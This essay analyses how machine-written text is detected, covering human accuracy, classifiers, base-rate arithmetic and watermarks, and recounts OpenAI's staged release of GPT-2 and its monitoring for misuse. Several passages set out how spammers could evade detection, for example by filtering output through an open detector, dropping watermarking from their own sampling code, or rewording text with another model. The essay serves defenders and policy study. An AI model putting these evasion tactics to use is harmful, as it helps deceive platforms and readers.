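They tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text machine-written would have scored 60%. Without the colours, the students did worse than that because they mistook too many machine-written texts for human ones, especially those by Heliograf, the Washington Post's program for writing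 up sports and election results. Every student used the colours in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Practice seems to help people recognise machine-written text. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito and colleagues showed people the first few words of a text and asked whether a person or a machine had written it, then repeatedly doubled the excerpt and asked again, up to 192 word pieces. Mechanical Turk workers performed at about chance. University students who had first gone through several examples together were right more than 70% of the time on the longest excerpts.

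"Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled" reported that people found text from top-k sampling harder to recognise than text from other methods, while software found it easier. Top-k sampling never picks the absurd words that would alert a reader, but it also leaves out some of the unlikely words that appear in human writing, and software can measure their absence.

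### Three kinds of detector

The detectors of 2019 fell into three groups, by Solaiman and colleagues' classification.

The simplest detector counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts. It learns from labelled examples which counts are typical of people and which of machines. It does not analyse grammar or meaning, but it is small and takes little computing power to run.

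Another approach, like GLTR, uses the language model itself, but without a human reader. The software uses the model to calculate the probability of the whole text and classifies the text as machine-written if the result passes a set threshold. This needs no further training.

The most accurate approach is to fine-tune a language model to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, on GPT-2's output and the web pages used to train GPT-2.

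| Detector | Text from the 124-million model | Text from the 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, words drawn from the full vocabulary | 88% | 74% |
| Word counts, top-k sampling with k = 40 | 97% | 93% |
| Probability threshold, top-k sampling with k = 40 | not given | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | varies with sampling | about 95% |

People wrote half the texts in these tests, so guessing would have scored 50%. The probability threshold did worse than counting words, even though it used the full GPT-2 model. Text from the larger model was also harder to detect, and OpenAI expected detection to become more difficult as models grew.

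### Sampling, length and fine-tuning

A simple calculation shows why sampling leaves a trace, and why short texts are hard to classify. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, consider a program that uses nucleus sampling with a total of 0.96. At every step it discards the least likely words, which together have 4% of the probability. If the model's probabilities describe human writing well, a person will use one of those discarded words about once in every 25. The chance that a person writes n words without using any of them is then:

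chance = 0.96ⁿ

A 20-word comment written by a person has a 44% chance of containing no unlikely words, so their absence is weak evidence that a program wrote it. The chance falls to 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. Real detectors can't apply this test as cleanly, because they can't determine exactly which words the program discarded.

Sampling from the full vocabulary avoids the telltale lack of unlikely words, but it sometimes picks an absurd word, and the text drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. Zellers and colleagues found that their model, Grover, was hardest to detect when it chose among the most likely words that together made up roughly 92 to 98 percent of the probability, where neither problem was severe.

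OpenAI's RoBERTa detector needed about 70 English words to pass 90% accuracy, and many reviews and forum comments are shorter. Its accuracy also depended heavily on its training examples. When OpenAI trained it only on top-k text from the largest GPT-2, it correctly classified 99% of top-k samples and human texts but did no better than chance on text sampled from the full vocabulary. Training it on nucleus samples instead gave 94 to 97% accuracy on text from all three sampling methods.

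Detection was harder when the generator had been fine-tuned. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left a detector unchanged, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%. OpenAI's detector was about as accurate on Adelani and colleagues' fake reviews. A fraudster who wants reviews has to fine-tune the model anyway to get the right style, which also makes the text harder to detect.

After training on 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 real ones, the largest Grover model could distinguish Grover's articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next-best system, a version of Google's BERT model. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a good generator is the generator itself, which became an argument for releasing such models. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa identified GPT-2's text better than one of the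 same size based on GPT-2, so defenders may not need a copy of the generator.

The 92% accuracy also depends on having thousands of examples from the right model. With only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, supplemented with text from a smaller one, accuracy was around 78%. A website facing a new spammer would have few confirmed examples and wouldn't know which model or settings had produced them.

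### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

Someone who removes spam needs to know how many of the flagged pages are really machine-written. This depends on how common machine-written pages are:

correct share of flags = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of all pages that are machine-written, c is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags.

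Suppose 1% of pages are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. Out of 10,000 pages, 100 are machine-written, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human-written pages, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged pages, about 16%, are machine-written. A site that deleted every flagged page would remove about five human-written pages for every machine-written one.

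In August 2019, OpenAI said that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99% of the time. When it released the largest GPT-2 model that November, OpenAI said its own detector, which was 95% accurate, was not accurate enough to use on its own.

Machine-written text has since become much more common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed more than 5 million web pages and estimated that, by August 2026, about 24% of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The same detector would be far more useful at that level:

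| Share of pages that are machine-written | Detector's accuracy on both kinds | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 16% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 24% | 95% | 86% |
| 24% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Even at 86%, one accusation in seven would be false. Many of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted are not spam, since the count also includes pages like a shop's website whose owner had AI correct the grammar.

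An unreliable detector is more useful for estimating the share of AI-written pages than for judging individual ones. In the 1% example, it flags 5.9% of all pages, far above the true share. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct this by calculating (5.9 − 5)/(95 − 5), which gives 1%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated the rate of false flags from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online, and allowed it to vary with language, length and type of site.

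Their results are also relevant to link farms. They ranked websites by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group and 11.6% in the highest. The two lowest groups accounted for almost four fifths of the increase since late 2021. This would be expected if machine-written sites struggle to get links, but those groups also include ordinary small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville.

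### Many texts from one source

A detector that misses nearly all machine-written text can still be useful if it almost never flags human writing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working in partnership with OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and ran the output through Grover's online detector. According to their report, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, detection fell steeply compared with ordinary GPT-2 text. Grover labelled only a small percentage of the generated extremist texts as machine-written, but it classified human texts correctly almost 100% of the time.

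The researchers pointed out that even one or two flags in a hundred texts from the same network would then be grounds for suspicion. If the detector catches 2% of a network's texts, and each text has the same chance independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag among 100 texts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The real chance is probably lower, because texts from the same model on the same subject resemble one another, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest.

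The result also depends on the exact figure behind "almost 100%", which Middlebury's sample was too small to establish. If the detector wrongly flags 1 human text in 1,000, an investigator checking 1,000 harmless groups with 100 texts each would find at least one flag in about 95 of them. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100, about 630 of the groups would have a flag, so a single flag would mean very little.

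Requiring two flagged texts per group reduces false alarms. With a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 harmless group in 200 would have two flagged texts, and investigators would still have a 60% chance of catching the machine-written network. But they first have to know which texts come from the same network, and they may not be able to tell from the text alone.

### Accounts and timing

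Large platforms therefore look at how accounts behave as well as what they post. OpenAI found in 2019 that public statements from Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all emphasised this kind of information, although none of the companies gave full details. Solaiman and colleagues mention several clues:

- how many accounts use the same internet address
- how long an account takes to write a given amount of text
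- when its posts appear, and in which time zone
- which other accounts it is connected to
- what device it uses, and how often it deletes posts

An account that posts a new 300-word comment every 20 seconds is either pasting text or using software, however natural the comments sound. A thousand accounts that all follow one another and nobody else look suspicious even if they have never posted. If models eventually write exactly as people do, detectors that examine only the text will fail, but posting speed and follow patterns will still provide evidence.

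Evidence of who controls an account is more useful for identifying manipulation than evidence that its posts were machine-written, because plenty of honest people use AI to write and some propagandists write everything themselves. A platform that removes a network because one person controls 500 accounts doesn't have to prove how that person wrote the posts.

Combining the two kinds of evidence reduces the problem of false flags. In the 1% example, the odds that a page was machine-written were 1 to 99 before the test. The detector flags a machine-written page 19 times as often as a human one (95% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. If a second clue from the account's behaviour is equally reliable and doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector, it multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, a probability of 78%.

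Operators can disguise behaviour too, as Weiss did with random waits and new internet addresses. Solaiman and colleagues said that account data was not a complete solution either. But every such disguise requires additional accounts, addresses or time, and GPT-2 did not reduce those requirements.

### Detection in 2026

OpenAI's prediction that detection would become harder has held for people but not, so far, for software working on ordinary AI text.

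*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time, across six experiments with 4,600 participants. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poetry, people were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants couldn't distinguish machine-written news from human news, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer. Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to help much. In one experiment covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

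Unlike most readers, people who use language models every day for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the phrases that gave it away. Ippolito's students likewise did better after studying examples.

Software has improved much more. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. So did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers simply prompted to classify the texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. If only 1% of pages were machine-written, about 99% of the pages flagged by a detector with Gemini's error rates would be machine-written, compared with 16% for the detector in the 2019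 example.

General-purpose models acquired this ability quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, was 55% accurate at judging who had written the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in late 2026. One likely reason is that today's commercial models have strong stylistic habits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model could do so for more than 35% of texts from the eight other developers tested. Many downloadable models come from those eight developers, and a careful spammer would probably choose one.

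One of the researchers works for Pangram. The test conditions were also fairly easy in some ways. The documents averaged 751 words, far more than a typical review or comment, and the researchers excluded non-English texts when counting false flags because they suspected that some were machine translations. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of those it flagged may have been AI-written. But if all were mistakes and the rate applied generally, only about two thirds of Gemini's flags would be correct if 1% of pages were machine-written.

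Smaller checks also found that false flags are now rare, but they can't show how rare. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, flagged none of 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 text in 100 would have about a 13% chance of passing that test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used a better control, essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled those essays as AI-written. Their error rates were considerably higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which is meant for texts that a person and a machine wrote together.

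Text that combines human and AI work remains difficult to identify. When a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time, while ProseLens, a detector built for research, did so only 48% of the time. Some of those texts had only very light edits, so it is debatable whether they count as machine-written.

Detection can also be weak in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a free detector that compares how well two related models predict a text, caught only about 15% of AI text in other languages. The operators OpenAI caught in 2025 posted in Chinese and Urdu as well as English.

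A spammer can also run texts through a detector before posting them. If 3% get past it, finding one that passes takes 33 attempts on average. At Pangram's listed price of 5 cents per 100 words, this would cost about $1.67 for a 100-word review, more than the dollar the human writer charged in the earlier example. But Pangram also has an open version that a spammer could run privately, and Visokay and colleagues found that its mistakes are closely related to those of the commercial version. Text that gets past the open version is therefore more likely to get past the commercial one.

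Cost limits the defenders too. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 to check 1,000 documents with one of the cheaper leading models. At that rate, checking the 25 billion spammy pages Google said it found each day in 2019 would cost $675 million a day. A search engine can use small detectors for most pages and save the expensive ones for doubtful cases, but the small ones make more mistakes.

### Watermarks

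The program that writes a text can also watermark it by choosing words in a pattern that readers don't notice but software can find. In one common method, before the program picks each word, it uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves. It then slightly favours green words. Several words usually fit, so the text still reads normally.

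Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words. A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time, so a 200-word text should contain 100 of them, give or take 14. The chance that such a person would use 140 by coincidence is less than one in ten million. The watermark's designer can calculate the false-alarm rate in advance, whereas the makers of an ordinary detector have to estimate theirs from samples of human writing.

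Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024, using a related method. The mark is weaker in short texts, and in passages where only one next word makes sense, because the program has fewer chances to favour green words. Rewording the text with another model can also remove much of the mark.

Anyone with GPT-2's weights could have avoided a watermark. The sampling code adds the mark as it picks words from the model's probabilities, and a user who has the weights can write their own sampling code without it. The same is true of the downloadable models of 2026. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can mark everything its model writes, but it can also see which customer asked for the text.

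## How the staged release of GPT-2 was run

Over nine months in 2019, OpenAI published the four versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, and it looked for misuse between releases. It could control little beyond who received the weights and when, and it could not take them back once they were public. Because OpenAI did not offer GPT-2 as an online service to the public that year, it could not see what people wrote with the model or cut off anyone who abused it.

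### The decision inside OpenAI

The fullest account of the decision comes from Shevlane, who conducted his interviews between 2019 and 2021. He uses the name Cameron for the senior staff member who remembered the phrase "deep fakes for text". According to Cameron, OpenAI made nearly all its release decisions informally, with people across the company trying out a new system and talking about what they had seen.

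They did this with GPT-2 during 2018 and grew more worried as training improved the samples, though Cameron said people were also confused about how dangerous the model was. Another interviewee said the midterm elections came up because misinformation had spread on Facebook around the elections of 2016 and 2018, and GPT-2 wrote fluently about things that had never happened. The midterms were over by the time OpenAI announced the model, so they can't explain why it withheld the larger versions in February, but the concern about them shows what kind of harm people had in mind.

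Around the turn of the year, Cameron posted samples in the company's internal chat and noted which ones the model had produced on its first try. His colleagues became much more alarmed, presumably because they saw that good text no longer depended on someone picking the best attempts. But they were reacting to striking samples. Kreps and McCain did not begin testing the model's stories on readers until July 2019.

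In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a neural network design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read this as a sign that similar models were coming, which added some urgency. They didn't expect Google to draw attention to the risks, and they wanted to speak first and influence how people discussed the technology. Timing also mattered because withholding a model achieves little once someone else has published an equally good one.

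OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing". He expected AI progress to accelerate, and thought researchers who had never practised withholding work would be unprepared when it became very important to do so, perhaps in five years.

As a precaution against misuse, the decision to hold back the larger models was worthwhile only if people would have misused them, but as a rehearsal it could succeed even if nobody would have. OpenAI gave both reasons in its February announcement, where it called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

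An interview from the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, supports Cameron's account. Its date matters because people can tidy up their reasons in hindsight, and by 2020 it was convenient to remember GPT-2 as a rehearsal. Miles Brundage pointed out in the interview that researchers had withheld models and code before. He thought the new part was that OpenAI did so explicitly because of misuse, and said so publicly to establish a norm for other laboratories. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, compared the announcement to a lawnmower company opening its publicity with the news that its mower leaks a little oil. He thought journalists felt that such flaws got too little coverage, and he hoped that offering them one would lead to a better discussion.

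Six years after the launch, Brundage, who no longer worked at OpenAI, objected to how the company described its handling of GPT-2 in a new post about safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not say it would publish the larger models. Shevlane notes that the policy at first looked like a partial release. In May OpenAI updated the post and introduced the term "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were meant to give people time to study each model and its effects before the next one came out.

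| Date in 2019 | Released | Mainly withheld | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124-million-parameter model, code for generating text, technical paper | Weights of the three larger models, training text, training code | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk; more time for AI researchers to discuss the implications |
| May | 355-million model, sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector | Weights of the two largest models, except for partners | Riskier than the smallest model but much less so than the largest; many others could already train something similar |
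| 20 August | 774-million model, a report, a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse | Weights of the largest model, except for partners | Little evidence of misuse, useful applications, progress with partners and on publication norms |
| 5 November | 1.5-billion model, a stronger detector, an updated report | Most of the training text | Text only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's; no strong evidence of misuse; a complete test case for other developers |

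In May, OpenAI published sample outputs for people studying detection and bias. It released about 250,000 from each model with top-k sampling and as many without it, or roughly 2 million in total. About half a million came from the largest model, six months before OpenAI released that model's weights. A spammer could have copied these samples but couldn't have requested more on a chosen subject.

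OpenAI published the model under a standard open-source licence and added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its text as machine-written. Shevlane doubts that the request was legally binding and knows of no attempt to enforce it. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that the company had considered using licences against misuse but could not enforce them everywhere, for example against authoritarian governments. Dishonest users also could not comply with the request, because a fake review, for example, is useless if it is labelled as machine-written.

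By November other groups had published larger language models. OpenAI wrote that it had nevertheless "continued with our original staged release plan" so that other developers would have a full example to learn from. But that plan didn't date from February, when OpenAI had announced no further releases. Even in August, OpenAI described releasing the largest model as its current plan, which a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change. OpenAI seems to have worked out the procedure as it went along. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it makes the precedent less useful, because a laboratory copying the method would need to know in advance what should stop the next release.

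### What OpenAI weighed

The closest thing to a set of criteria is a list of factors that OpenAI said it had considered before releasing the 355-million model in May:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work people still had to do
- how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon
- how people were using the model already released, along with experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe
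- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the generator of Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and from people the models might affect

These factors are sensible to consider, but OpenAI did not say how much weight each one carried or how much misuse would have led it to delay. It said it was still uncertain about some of them.

One of the factors was bound to favour release eventually, whatever the model's dangers. The argument that many people could already train a similar model gets stronger as computing gets cheaper and other groups publish their methods. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how outside attempts to copy GPT-2 were going, because laboratories tend to keep unpublished work private. By August, though, it had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded.

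Demand for beneficial uses was easier to see. By August, developers had used GPT-2 to correct grammar, complete computer code, write poetry, and run chatbots and games. All of these used the smaller models, and their variety led OpenAI to expect more from the larger ones. The same reasoning applies to harmful uses, since a model that writes better product descriptions also writes better fake reviews.

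OpenAI drew different conclusions from similar evidence about readers. In August, in the post that released the 774-million-parameter model, it wrote that Kreps and McCain's first results, in which people found GPT-2's stories almost as credible as real ones, made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it treated the later results as a reason to release the largest model, which scored on average only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter model, on a scale from 1 to 10.

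The two positions are compatible if a release is judged by how much it adds to what is already public. But if a laboratory compares each model only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one. The increase from the 355-million to the 774-million-parameter model was 0.65 points, more than three times the next increase, and OpenAI had released the larger model in August, two months before the test that measured the difference.

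The people making these decisions knew they had little evidence to guide them. Cameron told Shevlane that in April a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions. The next release came a month later. OpenAI turned to outside researchers to learn more.

### The research partners

In the May update OpenAI said that it was sharing the two largest models with selected partners. By August it had named four, each with its own subject:

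- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation misleads people.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in its text.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone had fine-tuned the model on a particular subject.

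None of the four partners had the task of finding out whether commercial spammers or search marketers would want GPT-2. The Texas project was the most relevant to spam and search marketing, and Cornell's work had some bearing on fake consensus. The choice of partners reflects the same concern with politics that had shaped the discussions inside OpenAI. As a result, the company could learn a good deal about whether GPT-2's text was convincing, but much less about whether a lack of convincing text was what held spammers back.

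Some partners received the model itself, while others could only generate text through a secure connection. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the legal agreement, under which partners could use the model only for the research they had agreed with OpenAI, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. Partners had to report progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

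Because of the veto, a paper showing that GPT-2 was unexpectedly dangerous might have been the hardest to get approved, even though it would have mattered most to the public. There is no sign that OpenAI used the veto this way. It publicised Middlebury's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, which did not help the case for release.

The bigger limitation was the small number of partners, because each agreement took long negotiations and every additional copy of the model made a leak or theft more likely. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, much as some genetics projects share data. In 2019, though, almost all AI researchers had to wait for the public release.

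Even researchers who applied for access could find it too restrictive. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team a demonstration version of one of the smaller unreleased models, without the weights or the ability to change how the model sampled words. Sampling strongly affects whether software can detect a text, so the team could not have studied the question that interested it most. These restrictions gave the team a reason to train a similar model of its own, and it built Grover.

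OpenAI also consulted people outside AI research, including activists, policymakers and companies that disinformation campaigns might target. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but, unlike disinformation experts, had no idea how someone might use a language model to bring down a government, for example.

In March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, held a dinner to discuss publication norms. The attendees did not agree on whether company laboratories should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. One of them, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left wanting to look into adding such a check, which was a modest start towards the precedent OpenAI hoped to set.

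### Watching for misuse

OpenAI's other main source of information was its own monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues say they watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and spoke with security experts and with policymakers in defence and intelligence. They kept the details secret because people tend to leave a forum once they know someone is watching it, a problem that researchers who study extremists also face. The secrecy was justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking how thorough the monitoring was.

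They divided potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources.

| Attackers | What they might do | What OpenAI could observe | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled people with few resources, acting out of ideology or curiosity | Prompt a model to write abusive text, or corrupt a system that learns from its users | Discussions on public forums | Talk of misuse, but little technical understanding |
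| People with moderate programming skills and resources | Build tools for webspam, spambots for forums and social media, or generators of fake news | Discussions and any code they shared publicly | Bots for Reddit and Discord with legitimate uses, but no clearly malicious code |
| Highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states | Run disinformation campaigns over long periods | Very little | Several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2 |

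Their example for the lowest tier was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Without any programming, users fed it offensive messages until it posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it down. GPT-2 did not learn from its users and came without a ready-made interface, which protected it from some misuse of this kind. But other people soon built interfaces, such as Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type a prompt and read the published models' output.

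Talk of misuse followed the publicity around the February announcement and had declined by the May release, so OpenAI's warning may have prompted some of the interest its staff then monitored. The people discussing misuse seemed to lack both the skills and the resources to carry it out, and only a few had announced explicit plans.

In November, OpenAI added that some of the discussion had been about spam and phishing. It had found no code or instructions for misusing GPT-2 and no actual cases of misuse, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

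OpenAI could say much less about state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that these groups were probably the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. The company left that work to governments and specialist firms, and supported outside research, such as the research at Middlebury and Cornell.

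They also expected the staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers, since a state could train its own model. Webspammers belong to the middle tier, so withholding the model might have hindered them. It therefore matters whether OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed them.

### What the monitoring would have missed

A forum is a good place to look for people who need others to join in, such as a group planning to harass someone. A spammer who can program doesn't need volunteers, and sharing a profitable method creates competitors. The forums OpenAI described were also known for disinformation and hate, so someone who wrote fake reviews or casino pages for a living would have had little reason to announce it there.

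In *Practical AI*, an article for a gambling trade magazine, Reilly describes a project of this kind. He had worked in search marketing for two decades and ran a website that earned money by referring customers to casinos. He wanted reviews of 883 casinos that would rank in Google without looking like duplicates. To get them, he copied text from existing sites and fine-tuned GPT-2 on it. He points out that a model trained on the pages of the leading casino-review site also learns where that site puts its links, so a newcomer can imitate its linking strategy without working it out.

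Reilly quotes OpenAI's statement about misuse and answers that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He thinks people were already using GPT-2 widely in competitive search markets such as gambling, pharmaceuticals and pornography, but he offers no evidence for this and no figures on how his own reviews ranked. He wrote the article after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so it doesn't prove that anyone was using GPT-2 this way before November 2019, but it does show that a person with moderate skills could use it for webspam without sharing any code. He found some of the larger versions impractical on his own computers, so the models that OpenAI withheld longest may have been of least use to him.

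Fake public comments would have been just as hard to notice. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that Weiss's program submitted the last of its Medicaid comments on 30 October 2019. Six days later, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nextgov did not cover the story until December, in *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019).

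Weiss meant no harm, so this wasn't misuse in the ordinary sense, and no one could fairly expect OpenAI to find out within a week. But someone with worse intentions could have done the same thing in March and told nobody. The comments appeared on a government website, under a subject unrelated to AI, and not on the forums that OpenAI was watching.

Reilly's slogan goes too far, though. Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there, as long as the search would probably have found it. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a certain kind of misuse is going on, and m the chance that monitoring would reveal it if it were. If monitoring never raises a false alarm, then after an unsuccessful search:

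chance that the misuse is going on = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%. For a hate group that plans its campaigns on a forum that OpenAI watches, m might be 80%, and finding nothing lowers the chance from 50% to about 17%. For a lone spammer, m might be 10%, and finding nothing lowers the chance to about 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same finding can be reassuring about hate groups and yet be almost no evidence about spammers. For state-backed groups, OpenAI's own description suggests that m was close to zero.

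OpenAI carefully reported "no strong evidence" of misuse and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. But that finding is hard to use as a reason to release the largest model, because nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had yet been able to misuse it. The monitoring covered the smaller versions, and the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only 11 weeks. OpenAI thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable, so a lack of interest in a weaker model is limited evidence about a stronger one.

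Criminals also need time to adopt new tools. Solaiman and colleagues made this point about the Reddit and Discord bots, which they did not expect to become complete malicious applications soon. That delay was a reason not to worry immediately, but it also meant that nine months without visible misuse showed little about the years to come. Clark later compared the decision to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen but still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

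The monitoring therefore suggested only that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 in public were mostly not capable of it, and that releasing a somewhat better model was unlikely to set off an immediate wave of abuse from them. The case for the November release depended more on the small difference between the two largest models. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote only slightly more convincing text than the one already public, a spammer would gain little from it, whether or not OpenAI had noticed any spam. Cameron also told Shevlane that the number of similar models available by then had contributed to the decision.

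## The arguments for and against withholding the model

People began arguing over GPT-2 within a day of the February announcement. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so the first critics and defenders treated its decision as a refusal to publish the full model rather than a delay.

### Time to prepare

In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results and publish them. It expected that withholding the weights would at first limit how many organisations did so and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences of such models. It also urged governments to do more to track what AI could do, how it was spreading and how it affected society.

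How long withholding the model would delay others from having one like it depended on the cost of training a copy. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that cost the day after the announcement. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, an organisation that teaches AI, and had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2.

OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it needed ten times the computing. A server with 8 processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Renting ten for a month would cost roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double that to $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead train the model on a single 8-processor machine, bought for about $20,000.

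Howard concluded that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and he welcomed the delay. He wasn't sure he wanted to promote a norm that "zero-day threats are OK in AI". In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has had time to prepare for.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected the comparison with computer security that OpenAI had invited by calling its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, researchers give the software's maker time to fix a flaw, then publish the details. With GPT-2, the weakness lay in how people respond to convincing text, so there was no maker to warn. OpenAI had also given no date for publishing the rest. EFF thought waiting would only increase the risk, because powerful institutions would copy the model while the public learned little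 about it.

Delaying the model's release helps only if someone uses the extra time. OpenAI used it to build a better detector and to have partners study the model. But in late October, eight months after the warning, Weiss's program could still submit a thousand comments to a government website.

### Fewer people able to misuse it

Howard was less happy that withholding the model would also deny it to small organisations without $100,000 to spend. He thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and such a government could easily afford to train its own model, unlike the people it targeted. Howard believed that those people would need the same tools to identify the campaign and push back, and that a large community would use those tools better than a few specialists could.

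He wrote mainly about the case for release because OpenAI had already made the case against it. He thought publishing the model would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding. His answer on whether OpenAI should release it was "Frankly, I don't know."

Other critics thought that a laboratory was the wrong place to control misuse. A professor told Shevlane that someone could stab a person in the eye even with a pen, and that society determines whether a technology does harm. Researchers at the software company Salesforce made a related argument based on cost. They put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT, Google's text-analysis model, for a new task cost about $3. A model's effects therefore depend heavily on the people who adapt it later, and the researchers argued that governance should not focus on the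 laboratory that trained it.

A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. If few people can pay for the training but almost anyone can adapt the result, a laboratory that publishes the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them. This is a good argument while training stays expensive. Willison noted that by 2024 someone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. He did not say which of the four sizes he meant, so the comparison with Howard's $100,000 is loose, but a price barrier of this kind doesn't last.

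### Practice for more dangerous models

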